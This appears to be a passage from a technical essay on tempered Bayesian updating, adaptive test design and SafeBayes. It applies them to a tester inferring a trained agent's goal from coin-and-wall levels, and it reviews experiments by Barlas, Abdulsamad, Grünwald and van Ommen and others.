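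The game against nature doesn't protect the tester from this kind of error, because the error uses a lot of the KL budget. If the agent's goal is W, raising W's rate in test A from 0.001 to 0.05 uses 0.148 nats. The same amount would be enough to raise W's rate in test B from 0.30 to 0.56, which would remove most of the difference between the goals. The budget therefore treats a tiny probability as one of the most reliable parts of the model, when for a goal tester it is probably one of the least reliable.

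A simple remedy is to set a minimum probability that every candidate must give each outcome. With a minimum of 0.05, B is the better test under every criterion in the table. However, when the tiny probability is correct, the minimum weakens the evidence. Seeing the agent turn back would then change the odds under Bayes' rule by a factor of 4 instead of 200.

Changing the loss also works, at least for the Gibbs gain. Using the β-divergence with β = 2, η = 1 and no floor, the gain is 0.005 for test A and 0.020 for test B. This loss limits how far one outcome can move the log odds, so an extreme prediction adds little to a test's gain when the tester plans her tests.

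### Reinforcing or correcting an early lead

The criterion can also determine whether the loop reinforces an early lead. In the path and ledge example, path levels favour C and ledge levels favour W. Suppose C is ahead, with probability 0.8.

| Criterion | Path level | Ledge level |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gain | 0.073 | 0.061 |
| Gibbs gain, η = 0.25 | 0.0069 | 0.0061 |
| Sibson's measure, η = 0.5 | 0.034 | 0.034 |
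| Sibson's measure, η = 0.25 | 0.017 | 0.018 |

Under both the ordinary gain and the Gibbs gain, the tester runs more path levels, which add to C's lead. Under Sibson's measure, the path and ledge levels tie exactly at η = 0.5. At η = 0.25 the ledge level is slightly better, and its results tend to bring the odds back towards even. A tester would want this for this agent, because she should not be confident in either goal.

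The tester can't count on this, though. With the alternative true rates of 0.6 and 0.4, where the ordinary gain keeps the odds near even, Sibson's measure at η = 0.25 would keep adding to the lead of whichever hypothesis got ahead first, and the expected log odds would pass 99 to 1 after about 63 tests. Changing the criterion changes which agents produce misleading results, and the tester can't tell whether hers is one of them without knowing its true rates.

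### Tests on which the candidates agree

No choice of η can make a test look worthwhile if all the candidates assign the same probabilities to its outcomes. The likelihood then cancels out of the posterior, so the belief doesn't change and every outcome contributes zero to both the ordinary gain and the Gibbs gain. Sibson's measure is also zero, because m(y | t)^(1/η) is the shared probability of the outcome, so the sum over outcomes is one and its logarithm is zero. Using a designer distribution makes no difference, because the log probability of the target can't rise if the belief doesn't change.

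Suppose the tester has a level with a walk-through end wall, like the one that revealed "move right" to Langosco and colleagues, and places the coin at the foot of the wall. C and W both predict that the agent stops there, with the same small chance of overshooting. An agent that follows "move right" would walk through the wall, and a few runs would show that something is missing from the list. But the level scores zero on every criterion in this section, so a loop that maximises any of them won't select it while a test that separates C from W is available.

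## What experiments show about down-weighted adaptive designs

The comparisons so far used invented agents and two or three candidates. Barlas and colleagues compared ordinary and tempered versions of the whole loop on a preference-learning task that is closer to a real goal test. The subject is a simulated agent with a fixed utility function, not a trained agent, but the experimenter, like a goal tester, must find out what the agent values by choosing what to ask it.

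### Ten questions about baskets

Each basket holds between 0 and 100 units of three goods. The agent compares two baskets and gives its preference on a slider from 0 to 1. Its utility for a basket x is

U(x) = (Σ a_i x_i^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where a_i is the weight it puts on good i, and ρ sets how readily it accepts one good in place of another. The experimenter doesn't know these values, or how far a given difference in utility moves the slider. She asks ten questions and updates after each. The simulation draws the agent's values from her own prior, so the right answer is always among her candidates.

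Barlas and colleagues ran the task under three conditions:

- Her model of the agent's answers is right.
- Each answer has a 40% chance of being an outlier, which is lower than the agent's real answer by 0.5 to 1.5. The slider stops at zero, so at least half of the outliers end up there.
- The noise in the answers is four or ten times as large as she assumes.

The tempered loop used η = 0.6, chose questions by the Gibbs gain and updated with the power posterior. Two other arms also updated with the power posterior but chose questions by the ordinary gain or at random. The table gives the average error over 50 runs, with standard errors. The error is the root-mean-square difference between random draws from the experimenter's forecasts and random draws from the agent's real answers, without outliers, on 500 fixed pairs of baskets. Both sets of draws contain noise, so even perfect forecasts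 would have an error above zero.

| Questions chosen by | Update | Model right | Outliers | Wrong noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gain | Bayes' rule | 0.144 ± 0.013 | 0.205 ± 0.019 | 0.346 ± 0.023 |
| Gibbs gain | tempered | 0.139 ± 0.012 | 0.150 ± 0.012 | 0.322 ± 0.026 |
| Ordinary gain | tempered | 0.169 ± 0.015 | 0.189 ± 0.019 | 0.354 ± 0.026 |
| Chance | tempered | 0.131 ± 0.011 | 0.155 ± 0.012 | 0.354 ± 0.024 |

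With outliers, tempering both steps cuts the error from 0.205 to 0.150, a difference of 2.5 standard errors if we treat the arms as independent. Tempering the update alone cuts the error only to 0.189, a difference of 0.6 standard errors. But random questions with a tempered update give an error of 0.155, which is 0.3 standard errors from the result of tempering both steps. Detecting a real gap of that size at two standard errors would take about 2,200 runs of each arm instead of 50.

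There is fairly good evidence that the tempered loop does better than the ordinary one when 40% of the answers are outliers. There is no evidence that choosing questions by the Gibbs gain yields better questions than choosing them at random, and it takes longer. A run with outliers took about 2.2 hours with the Gibbs gain and 1.3 hours with random questions.

The experiment also can't show how much of the improvement is due to tempering. No arm combined random questions with Bayes' rule, so random questions alone might account for all of it.

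When the model was right, random questions did best, at 0.131 compared with 0.144 for the ordinary loop. The difference is less than one standard error, but one would expect adaptive questions to do clearly better in this case. One possible reason they didn't is that Barlas and colleagues scored the forecasts on randomly drawn pairs of baskets, which resemble random questions. The expected gain counts anything learned about the agent's values, whether or not it matters for those pairs. Another possible reason is that each question has six adjustable quantities, so the search may often have missed the best question.

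They repeated the task with other exponents. These are the errors with outliers, each with a standard error between 0.012 and 0.019:

| η | Gibbs gain | Ordinary gain | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.152 | 0.154 | 0.150 |
| 0.6 | 0.150 | 0.189 | 0.155 |
| 0.8 | 0.168 | 0.187 | 0.146 |

All three arms use a tempered update. Random questions have a slightly lower error than the Gibbs gain at η = 0.2 and 0.8, and a slightly higher one at 0.6. At η = 0.2, the method of choosing questions makes almost no difference. The ordinary gain does worse at the two larger exponents, which suggests that it is a poor way to choose questions when many answers are outliers and the update still gives them much weight.

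Tempering did little to correct for wrong assumptions about the noise in this task, probably because the exponents were too large. With Gaussian noise, tempering is the same as assuming a variance of σ²/η, so an experimenter would need η = 1/16 if the noise's standard deviation were four times what she assumed, and η = 1/100 if it were ten times. This equivalence is only approximate here, because the slider squashes the noise and its scale is partly unknown, but even η = 0.2 is well above both values.

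### Why low exponents make the Gibbs gain hard to estimate

When outcomes are continuous, the experimenter usually has to estimate the Gibbs gain by sampling. Barlas and colleagues draw outcomes from the ordinary model, with density p, and then reweight each draw by p^η/p = p^(η−1). When η is below 1, outcomes that the model considers unlikely get large weights. If a few draws carry most of the weight, the estimate is as unreliable as one from a much smaller sample. The *effective sample size* is the number of equally weighted draws that would be about as reliable. As a fraction of the actual number, it is

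(average weight)² ÷ (average squared weight)

In the linear regression task described below, this fraction was 0.97 at η = 0.8 but only about 0.32 at η = 0.4.

The second figure is probably too optimistic. For Gaussian noise, exact integration gives a fraction of √(2η − 1)/η in a very large sample. At η = 0.8 that is 0.968, which matches the reported value. At η = 0.5 it reaches zero, and below 0.5 the average squared weight is infinite. A sample of 10,000 draws still gives a positive fraction because it misses most of the rare draws with enormous weights. Larger samples would tend to give smaller fractions.

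Two of the other tasks, on drug concentrations and hidden signals, used power posteriors with exponents of 0.2 and 0.4 and Gaussian noise. In those runs, the loop therefore ranked tests less reliably than the number of draws suggests, which may have contributed to some of the weak results below. The problem comes from the distribution used for the draws. It is simple to fix for Gaussian noise, because drawing from a Gaussian with variance σ²/η makes the weights equal.

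A goal tester with a short list of candidates and two or three possible outcomes can add up the terms instead of sampling. If the outcome is a long text or a trajectory, she can do this only after sorting the outcomes into a few categories.

Even with reliable weights, the test with the highest estimate is often one whose estimate is too high. In a ten-dimensional regression, Abdulsamad and colleagues found that a standard optimiser working from sampled estimates of Sibson's measure fell about 10% short of the best achievable value. A randomised rule that favours high estimates without committing to a single test fell only about 2% short. These figures hardly changed between η = 0.056 and η = 1, so this error affects ordinary designs about as much.

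### Tempering when the prior is far from the truth

In the linear regression task, the experimenter chooses where to take each of ten measurements and fits a straight line to them. Her prior for the intercept and the slope is centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, but the true values are between 3 and 10 in absolute value. In the drug task, she chooses when to take one blood sample from each of five patients. In the signal task, she takes 30 measurements to locate two hidden sources.

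Barlas and colleagues scored these tasks mainly by the *maximum mean discrepancy*, a distance between the forecast and true distributions of outcomes that is zero when they are equal. The table compares loops that use ordinary design and updating with loops that temper both.

| Task | η | Model right | Outliers | Wrong noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 1 | 0.134 | 0.548 | 0.162 |
| Regression | 0.8 | 0.189 | 0.571 | 0.177 |
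| Regression | 0.4 | 0.404 | 0.688 | 0.354 |
| Drug concentration | 1 | 0.111 | 0.516 | 0.237 |
| Drug concentration | 0.8 | 0.096 | 0.511 | 0.223 |
| Drug concentration | 0.2 | 0.264 | 0.499 | 0.245 |
| Signals in two dimensions | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.124 | 0.046 |
| Signals in two dimensions | 0.4 | 0.003 | 0.087 | 0.050 |

In the regression task, tempering made the forecasts worse under every condition, including the one with outliers. At η = 0.8 the differences with outliers and with wrong noise are within one standard error, but at η = 0.4 all three differences are large. The prior is the likely cause. Suppose the true intercept is 10, the noise has a standard deviation of 1.2, and the experimenter splits her ten measurements evenly between the two ends of the range. Her posterior for the intercept is centred on average at 8.7 under Bayes' rule and at 7.4 with η = 0.4. A tester whose prior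 strongly favours the wrong goal would have the same problem, because tempering slows the correction of a bad prior.

In the drug task, setting η = 0.2 more than doubled the distance when the model was correct. With outliers, it reduced the distance only from 0.516 to 0.499, which is well within measurement error. The power posterior helped most clearly in the signal task with outliers, where the distance fell by about 30%, though with only 20 runs per arm the difference is about 1.5 standard errors.

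### Much of the gain came from another loss

In these three tasks, Barlas and colleagues got their best results with outliers from weighted score matching, the loss that gives less weight to observations far from a central value. It reduced the distance from 0.516 to 0.367 in the drug task and from 0.124 to 0.039 in the signal task, much larger improvements than the power posterior achieved.

The drug result is less impressive than it looks. With weighted score matching, the distance was 0.348 when the model was right and almost the same when half the measurements were wrong, so an experimenter would probably learn little from either dataset. The method also depended heavily on the exponent. At η = 0.8, its distance with outliers was 0.732, worse than under Bayes' rule.

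In the regression task, score matching improved the forecasts even when the model was right, from 0.134 to 0.081 without the weights and to 0.077 with them. Robustness can't explain this, but a short calculation can. With Gaussian noise of variance σ², and leaving out constants, the loss of a candidate that predicts μ is

- (y − μ)²/(2σ²) for the log loss
- (y − μ)²/σ⁴ for unweighted score matching

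The score matching loss is 2/σ² times the log loss, so at η = 1 it gives exactly the power posterior with an exponent of 2/σ². The noise around the true lines in the experiment had standard deviations of 1.2, 1 and 0.8, which made the effective exponents 1.4, 2 and 3.1. The "robust" loss in effect gave the data more weight than Bayes' rule does, which helped the experimenter overcome her poor prior.

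Barlas and colleagues also separated the effect of the choice of measurements from that of the update, by reanalysing the ordinary loop's measurements with weighted score matching. When the model was right, the reanalysis alone reduced the distance from 0.134 to 0.081, and choosing measurements by the Gibbs gain as well reduced it to 0.077. With outliers, the corresponding figures were 0.548, 0.503 and 0.480. They conclude that the ordinary designs are not optimal for the new update, which may be true, but the further reduction from choosing measurements by the Gibbs gain is at most about half a standard error in both cases.

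In the signal task with outliers, the Gibbs gain did better than random positions when both used weighted score matching, with a distance of 0.039 compared with 0.065. The ordinary gain gave a distance of 0.051. Adaptive choice does seem to matter here, presumably because a random position is usually too far from either source to be informative.

### Heavy tails and overdispersed counts

Abdulsamad and colleagues chose two problems that they could solve exactly, so errors in estimating the criterion don't affect the results. They ran 10,000 simulated experiments for each result, which makes small differences easier to trust.

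The first is a straight-line regression in which the experimenter assumes Gaussian noise, but the real noise has heavier tails, so large errors are more common than she assumes. The second is an A/B test that divides 100 people between two variants and counts the successes in each group. She assumes that people in a group succeed independently at a fixed rate, but each group's rate varies randomly around the variant's true rate. The counts are therefore *overdispersed*, meaning they vary more than they would under her model.

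The score is the root-mean-square error of the posterior mean, which directly measures how well the experimenter has learned the unknown quantities, unlike the forecasts in the basket task. The "best" designs maximise Sibson's measure at the given η. At η = 1, this measure is the ordinary gain.

| η | Regression, random | Regression, best | A/B test, random | A/B test, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
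| 0.056 | 0.462 | 0.247 | 0.101 | 0.075 |
| 0.115 | 0.478 | 0.250 | 0.090 | 0.071 |
| 0.237 | 0.522 | 0.253 | 0.090 | 0.073 |
| 0.487 | 0.591 | 0.256 | 0.098 | 0.089 |
| 1 | 0.682 | 0.257 | 0.109 | 0.106 |

In the regression, choosing a good design reduces the error far more than choosing a good exponent. At η = 1, replacing random designs with the best one cuts the error from 0.682 to 0.257, and tempering then cuts it only to 0.247. With random designs, tempering cuts the error by about a third. Tempering seems to have mostly protected the experimenter from badly chosen tests.

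In the A/B test, the ordinary gain is barely better than chance, and tempering cuts the error of the best design by about a third. Another comparison helps separate the effect of the update from that of the design. The Gibbs gain puts 42 people in the first group at both η = 1 and η = 0.278, and with this design the lower exponent reduces the error from 0.106 to 0.083. Sibson's measure at η = 0.278 puts only 18 people in the first group, which reduces the error further, to 0.075. Roughly three quarters of the total improvement therefore comes from the update.

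At exponents of 0.147 and below, all 100 people get the second variant under Sibson's measure, and the experimenter relies on her prior for the first. This is an extreme case of the narrowing that low exponents can cause. It works here because the simulation draws the true success rates from her prior, so her prior gives the best possible guess about the untested variant. A goal tester has no guarantee that her prior is this good. If she stopped testing one of her candidates because her exponent was low, she would be relying on the probability she gave it at the start.

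Abdulsamad and colleagues also checked how often the experimenter's credible regions contained the true values. Under Bayes' rule, the regions contained them much less often than their stated probability. Smaller exponents narrowed this gap, though at the smallest exponents some regions became too wide. Overdispersion is an especially favourable case for tempering. People in the same group share a random shift in their success rate, so 100 of them carry less information than 100 independent people, and tempering roughly corrects for this by counting them as fewer.

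### Changing only the choice of tests

R-IDeA, a method by Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2026), leaves Bayes' rule alone and changes only how tests are chosen. It penalizes the expected gain when the chosen tests differ too much from a reference set on which the experimenter wants good predictions. Barlas and colleagues included it as a baseline in every task except the one with baskets.

In the regression task it did slightly better than the ordinary loop when the model was right, with a distance of 0.128 compared with 0.134, and when the noise was wrong, with 0.137 compared with 0.162. With outliers it did much worse, at 0.721 compared with 0.548, and in the drug task with outliers it reached 1.35 compared with 0.52. This is not surprising, because once an outlier has arrived, Bayes' rule counts it fully however well the experimenter chose the test. Barlas and colleagues add that R-IDeA uses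 separate real data to guide its choices and so may not discard information from outliers. (Its root-mean-square error in the drug task was only 0.24 when the model was right. By their formula the measurement noise alone should produce at least 0.32, so the distance is the safer guide.)

These experiments may not be a fair test of R-IDeA, which is meant to keep the collected data representative. The faults were in individual measurements, and choosing representative tests doesn't reduce them. A wrong response curve, such as a straight line fitted to a quadratic, would be a fairer test.

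Overstall and colleagues use their flexible designer distribution to account for the possibility that the assumed response curve is wrong. Their examples include linear models, counts and times until an event.

Barlas and colleagues compared the Gibbs gain with a version of this criterion in the regression task. The distances were 0.077 for the Gibbs gain and 0.097 for the other criterion when the model was right, 0.480 and 0.489 with outliers, and 0.113 and 0.123 with wrong noise. Each difference was below two standard errors. The comparison also used the experimenter's own model as the designer distribution, while Overstall and colleagues ask for one closer to the truth than that model. It therefore provides little evidence about their method as they intended it.

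### Tempering in a search for the best option

*Bayesian optimisation* searches for the setting with the best result, such as the most productive temperature for a chemical process. It usually fits a flexible curve, a Gaussian process, to the results so far and uses it to pick the next setting. Li and Luo (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Optimization via Tempered Posteriors*, point out that the search often concentrates near the best setting found so far, which makes the fitted curve overconfident in the region that guides the next choice.

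The tempered update has a proven upper bound on *regret*, the total shortfall compared with always using the best setting. This worst-case bound is strictly better than the one for the ordinary update. The method also lowers the exponent while prediction errors are larger than expected under the model, and returns it towards 1 as the predictions improve.

The feedback they describe resembles the path and ledge example. But a search only has to end up at a good setting, so it can succeed without a correct model. A goal tester has no such setting to find. If her candidates are all wrong, she can't tell from a bound on regret how wrong her posterior is.

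### Faulty data and missing goals

In all the experiments by Barlas and colleagues and by Abdulsamad and colleagues, the candidates included the right answer. The experimenter knew the form of the utility function, the drug model or the line, and was wrong only about the noise or how many measurements were faulty. Barlas and colleagues say that they did not study errors in the form of the model. "Move right" causes an error of that kind, because no setting of the tester's known quantities describes it.

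The closest evidence on cases where the true hypothesis is missing comes from a gambling study by Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues, in which assuming noisier choices reduced the harm from adaptive testing. This assumption did not give the experimenter the right theory of how people choose. The researchers scored her predictions, which can improve without the right theory.

Goal tests can also contain faulty data, for example if a bug ends some episodes early or the tester's software misreads a result. The results with outliers are relevant here, but they don't carry over directly to a test whose only outcomes are "coin" and "wall", because a false "wall" looks exactly like a true one.

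Suppose the agent's goal is C and it goes to the coin 80% of the time, but 40% of episodes end with a false "wall". The recorded rate of coin outcomes is then 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and the log odds drift towards W by 0.055 nats per test. An exponent of 0.6 slows the drift to 0.033 nats per test but does not reverse it, so the tester still eventually becomes certain of W, even though the correct goal, C, was on her list.

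The outliers in the basket task were also one-sided, since they always lowered the answer. But each good could appear mostly in the first basket or mostly in the second, so the same fault counted in the good's favour in some questions and against it in others. A goal tester can sometimes balance out a fault in the same way. If the false results come from a bug that always registers the object on the right, she can put the coin on the right in half of her levels. The recorded coin rate is then 0.88 on those levels and 0.48 on the others, which averages 0.68. Under Bayes' rule, the drift is then 0.5 nats per test towards C.

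## Choosing the exponent with SafeBayes

Most of the researchers in the previous section fixed η in advance, and the value that worked best differed from task to task. *SafeBayes*, which Peter Grünwald proposed in 2012, chooses η from the data instead. Grünwald and van Ommen tested it in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2017) on a regression problem where Bayes' rule does badly even though the right regression line is among the hypotheses.

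### A regression in which Bayes' rule picks too many variables

An experimenter wants to predict an outcome from up to 50 variables. Only the first four matter, each with a coefficient of 0.1. She doesn't know this, so she considers 51 models, where model k uses the first k variables and k runs from 0 to 50. Every model assumes Gaussian noise with the same variance at every data point.

In one version of the experiment, that assumption is true. In the other, about half the points are "easy", meaning that all the variables and the outcome are zero. The remaining points have a noise variance of 1/20 instead of 1/40, so the average variance over all points is the same in both versions. The easy points lie exactly on the true regression line, so one would expect them to do no harm.

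With even noise, Bayes' rule did very well. With uneven noise, the posterior moved to increasingly large models as data came in, and its squared error was about three times the lowest possible until about 100 observations. The errors it predicted were also smaller than its actual errors. These results are averages over 30 runs. The posterior eventually recovered, but this took far more data when the experimenter allowed 100 variables instead of 50.

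SafeBayes soon settled on the four-variable model. It needed about twice as many observations to reach a given error as it did with even noise, which is reasonable when half the points carry almost no information. With even noise, it performed only slightly worse than Bayes' rule. In a similar problem with polynomial curves and 100 points, it chose an η of about 0.4.

Grünwald and van Ommen admit that they chose the example "evilly". They don't prove that Bayes' rule would fail forever with unlimited variables, though its slower recovery with 100 variables suggests it would. With one commonly recommended prior, Bayes' rule worked when half the points were easy, but not when somewhat more than half were. When the easy points varied a little instead of being exactly zero, the same problems appeared on a smaller scale. Grünwald and van Ommen also cite a preliminary report in which SafeBayes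 clearly beat Bayes' rule on temperatures at Seattle airport and air pollution in London, so the problem isn't confined to artificial data.

### How bad hypotheses combine into a good forecast

The explanation starts with the *combined forecast*, the average of the candidates' predictions weighted by their posterior probabilities. Under Bayes' rule, its total log loss on a record of tests is

−ln Σ p(g) × p(data | g)

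The sum is at least as large as each of its terms, so this total can exceed the loss of the best-fitting candidate by at most ln(1/p(best)), where p(best) is that candidate's prior probability. With two equally probable goals, the limit is ln 2, or 0.693 nats, however many tests are run. Grünwald and van Ommen use a more general bound of this kind, due to Andrew Barron, that holds even when every hypothesis is wrong.

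It is tempting to conclude that the posterior must settle on the best-fitting hypothesis, but a mixture of worse hypotheses can also meet the bound. In the running example with q = 0.6, C has an expected log loss of 0.778 nats per test and W has 1.055. An even mixture of the two predicts the coin with probability 0.5 and has an expected loss of only 0.693. Grünwald and van Ommen use the name *hypercompression* for cases where the combined forecast does better on the data than the best-fitting hypothesis. (The name comes from data compression, where a better forecast gives a shorter code.)

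In the regression, the combined forecast had a very small variance at the easy points, so it scored extremely well there. Its predicted values were wrong at the other points, but it lost less there than it gained at the easy ones. After about 90 observations in one run, it was more than 30 nats ahead of the best-fitting hypothesis. An experimenter who trusted her model and prior would have given a lead that large a probability of less than one in ten trillion.

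Hypercompression can occur only if mixing the hypotheses gives predictions that none of them makes alone. Grünwald and van Ommen call the misspecification "bad" if such a mixture is closer to the truth than any single hypothesis, and "benign" otherwise. The misspecification of C and W is bad whenever the agent's true rate is between 0.2 and 0.8, because some mixture is then closer to that rate than either goal is.

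A short list of goals is still much safer than the regression. The sum above is a weighted average of the likelihoods, so it can't exceed the largest of them. The combined forecast can therefore beat C on a record only while W is ahead of C, and with q = 0.6 that seldom lasts. With 50 variables, a bad hypothesis has many more ways to get ahead by luck. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014), the longer first version, makes this point with the same two predictions, 0.8 and 0.2. It also cites a classification problem with infinitely many hypotheses in which the posterior favours bad ones forever, though not always the same ones.

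### The procedure

SafeBayes scores each exponent by how well individual candidates predict the next observation:

1. Choose a grid of exponents. In the main regression experiment, the grid was 1, 2^(−1/3), 2^(−2/3) and so on down to 2^(−8), which is about 0.004.
2. For each η and each observation i, compute the power posterior from the first i − 1 observations.
3. Work out every candidate's log loss on observation i, and average these losses using the posterior probabilities as weights.
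4. Add up the averages over all observations.
5. Keep the η with the smallest total, or the largest such η if there is a tie.

In symbols, the total for an exponent is

S(η) = Σ_i Σ_g p_η(g | first i − 1 observations) × [−ln p(y_i | g, t_i)]

This is the expected loss from drawing a single candidate at random from the posterior before each test and predicting with it alone. Scoring the candidates separately removes the advantage that hypercompression gives the combined forecast, which scores well just when the posterior puts its weight on bad hypotheses. Because of that advantage, the more obvious method of scoring the combined forecast leads to an η close to 1 in the regression.

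The version above is R-SafeBayes, where R stands for "randomised". I-SafeBayes ("in-model") first averages the parameters over the posterior, then scores the single hypothesis with those average values. In the regressions, I-SafeBayes usually had the smaller squared error, but its predicted errors were too large, and those of R-SafeBayes were more accurate. Wu and Martin got better results from R-SafeBayes in their examples.

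A goal tester will usually need the R version, because the average of "reach the coin" and "reach the wall" is not a goal. She could average the two predicted rates instead, but that would give the combined forecast again. Grünwald and van Ommen note in the supplement to the 2017 paper that the I version depends on how the model is parameterized, and that it can't be used if averaging the parameters leads outside the model.

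### The mixability gap

The *mixability gap* is the difference between the average loss of the candidates and the loss of their combined forecast. When C and W are equally probable, their average loss is 0.916 nats whichever way the agent goes, and the combined forecast has a loss of 0.693, so the gap is 0.223. Once C's probability reaches 0.996, the gap is below 0.01, because the combined forecast is then almost the same as C's.

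Grünwald and van Ommen prove that, under some conditions, an experimenter who believes her model should expect the total gap to grow very slowly. A large total therefore suggests that something is wrong. When q is 0.5, the log odds of C and W keep returning to zero, and each return adds to the gap, so the total grows roughly like √n. The total can therefore reveal a problem that isn't visible in the latest posterior.

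For exponents below 1, the definition replaces the loss of the combined forecast with the *mix loss*:

−(1/η) × ln Σ p_η(g | earlier data) × p(y | g, t)^η

At η = 1, the mix loss is the combined forecast's log loss. The SafeBayes total is the total mix loss plus the total mixability gap. A smaller η tends to reduce the gap but raises the mix loss, because the posterior learns more slowly. SafeBayes chooses the η that minimizes the total.

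### A condition for a safe exponent

How small does η have to be? Write G for any candidate and "best" for the best-fitting one. An exponent is safe if

E[(p_G / p_best)^η] ≤ 1 for every candidate G

where p_G and p_best are the probabilities that the two candidates gave to the outcome, and the average is over the agent's true behaviour. Statisticians call this the *central condition*.

Grünwald and van Ommen explain it by constructing a new model. For each candidate G, they multiply the true probability of every outcome by (p_G/p_best)^η. This factor is 1 for the best-fitting candidate, so its new probabilities are the true ones and the new model is correctly specified. Applying Bayes' rule to this model gives the power posterior, because the true probabilities and the powers of p_best cancel. The condition ensures that each candidate's new probabilities add up to at most 1. If they add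 up to less, one can assign the remainder to an imaginary outcome that never occurs. The theorems about correctly specified models then apply to the power posterior too.

In the running example with q = 0.6, C fits best. The ratio p_W/p_C is 1/4 if the agent goes to the coin and 4 if it goes to the wall, so the condition is

0.6 × 4^(−η) + 0.4 × 4^η ≤ 1

Let x = 4^η, so that the condition is 0.4x + 0.6/x ≤ 1. Multiplying by x and rearranging gives 0.4x² − x + 0.6 ≤ 0, which holds for x between 1 and 1.5. The largest safe exponent is therefore ln 1.5 / ln 4 ≈ 0.29. At η = 1, the left-hand side of the original condition is 1.75, so the condition fails.

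Each test multiplies the tempered odds of W over C by (p_W/p_C)^η. If the odds start even and this factor averages at most 1, the chance that W's odds *ever* reach 99 to 1 is at most 1 in 99. The actual chance is 0.8% at η = 0.29 and 20% at η = 1, which is Bayes' rule. A safe exponent keeps the risk of becoming 99% sure of the worse candidate about as low as the posterior implies. But at η = 0.29 the expected log odds in favour of C take about 57 tests to pass 99 to 1, compared with 17 under Bayes' rule.

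For a true rate q between 0.5 and 0.8, the largest safe exponent is ln(q/(1 − q)) / ln 4. It is 1 at q = 0.8, 0.61 at 0.7 and 0.14 at 0.55. At 0.5 it is zero, so no positive exponent is safe. The tester can't calculate this limit without knowing q, and if she knew q, she could add a candidate with that rate to her list. She can use SafeBayes in the hope of finding a suitable exponent without knowing q.

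### SafeBayes on six tests

Suppose the agent goes to the coin, coin, wall, coin, wall and coin. The table splits the SafeBayes total into its two parts.

| η | Total mix loss | Total mixability gap | SafeBayes total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.744 | 0.729 | 5.473 |
| 0.5 | 5.051 | 0.585 | 5.636 |
| 0.25 | 5.262 | 0.341 | 5.603 |
| 0 (no learning) | 5.498 | 0 | 5.498 |

SafeBayes keeps η = 1, which gives C a probability of 0.94, although both goals are wrong if the true rate is 0.6. The margin over no learning is only 0.025 nats on this short record, but more tests wouldn't correct the choice. If q is 0.6, a lead of any given size is more likely to belong to C than to W after any number of tests. The average loss is therefore lowest when the posterior puts as much probability as possible on the leading goal, which on this grid means η = 1, well above the safe limit of 0.29. A tester who uses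 η = 1 and stops at odds of 99 to 1 will name W in 16% of runs, as before.

When q is 0.5, C and W each have an expected loss of 0.916 on every test. Every weighting of the two has the same expected loss, so every η has the same expected total loss, and chance decides which η SafeBayes chooses. The mixability gap grows at η = 1, as Grünwald and van Ommen say it should, but the mix loss falls by the same amount on average, so this warning sign doesn't affect the choice of η.

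In the regression, the leading hypotheses often predicted poorly, so SafeBayes chose a smaller exponent. With C and W, the leading hypothesis is usually the better of the two, even though it predicts worse than a fair coin toss would. SafeBayes looks for the exponent at which the listed candidates, taken one at a time, predict well, but it doesn't test whether any of them predicts well enough to believe.

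The score that Grünwald and van Ommen reject would give the opposite result here. On the six tests, the combined forecast has a total loss of 4.74 at η = 1, 4.31 at η = 0.25 and 4.16 at η = 0, so the tester would choose η = 0 and keep the probability of each goal at one half. This result is sensible for this agent, but the same score gave no protection in the regression.

The order of the outcomes also matters. If both visits to the wall come first, followed by the four visits to the coin, the total is 5.69 at η = 1 and 5.50 at η = 0. On the published grid, SafeBayes then chooses the smallest exponent, 0.004, and leaves C at 0.503 instead of 0.941. The order wouldn't matter under Bayes' rule. Grünwald and van Ommen consider this dependence on order a major disadvantage of SafeBayes. A goal test at least has a natural order, but a tester should be wary of a conclusion that depends on which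 result happened to come first.

### What the guarantee assumes

Grünwald's original theorem says that, with the η that SafeBayes chooses, the posterior eventually concentrates on the best-fitting hypothesis. It makes three assumptions about the problem:

- The observations are independent draws from one distribution.
- The ratio between the probabilities that any two hypotheses give to an outcome never exceeds some fixed limit.
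- The prior gives enough probability to hypotheses close to the best-fitting one.

The theorem applies to the average of all the posteriors so far, not to the latest one. On the first six-test record, C has a probability of 0.87 under this average and 0.94 under the latest posterior. Grünwald and van Ommen suspect that only the proof needs the averaging, and averaging made little difference to SafeBayes in their experiments.

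C and W easily meet the second assumption, because their ratio never exceeds 4. A candidate that gives zero probability to something the agent might do would violate it. The third assumption holds automatically for a short list on which every candidate has some prior probability. But the benefit is small, since the ordinary posterior also ends up at C when q is 0.6 and the tester repeats one test.

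An adaptive test breaks the first assumption because the tester chooses each level according to earlier outcomes. A tester who repeats one level, or draws levels at random in fixed proportions, can satisfy it if the agent doesn't learn or remember earlier episodes. Grünwald and van Ommen warn that data that break this assumption may be harder to handle, because Barron's bound isn't always available.

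If the same candidate fits best on every available level, and η meets the condition on each level separately, the 1-in-99 limit holds however the tester chooses levels, because the average factor for the next test is at most 1 whichever level she picks. This doesn't guarantee that SafeBayes will find such an η.

On path levels, C fits best, and the largest safe exponent is about 0.34. On ledge levels, W fits best. The average of (p_W/p_C)^η is therefore above 1 for every positive η, so the 1-in-99 limit fails for all of them.

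SafeBayes also has to score all the exponents on a single record. If the tester ran the loop at η = 1, she selected the tests using the posterior at η = 1. She can recompute the posterior at η = 0.25 from the same outcomes, but she might have selected different tests if she had run the loop at 0.25. The scores show which exponent would have predicted best on the levels she tested, which may be the levels where her predictions are least reliable.

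### Later work and criticism

*Fast Rates for General Unbounded Loss Functions* (2016) studies the central condition without requiring bounded ratios. It shows that, under certain assumptions, some positive exponent is safe for generalized linear models. These models include logistic regression, which has the same form as the softmax agent with two actions. The result doesn't cover outcomes with *polynomial tails*, where extreme values aren't rare enough to meet its assumptions.

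That limit matters little if the only outcomes are "coin" and "wall", but it could matter if the tester measured distances or times. *Posterior concentration and fast convergence rates for generalized Bayesian learning* (2021) uses a different condition to show that Bayesian linear regression can still learn quickly with such heavy-tailed errors. The central condition is therefore sufficient for good behaviour but not necessary.

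*Safe-Bayesian Generalized Linear Regression* (2019) reports that tempering can do much better than Bayes' rule in linear and logistic regression. It also describes SafeBayes as "computationally very slow" and suggests cross-validation as a possible replacement, but doesn't prove that cross-validation finds a safe exponent. SafeBayes is fast enough for a short list of goals, since 25 exponents and 100 tests require only 2,500 small updates.

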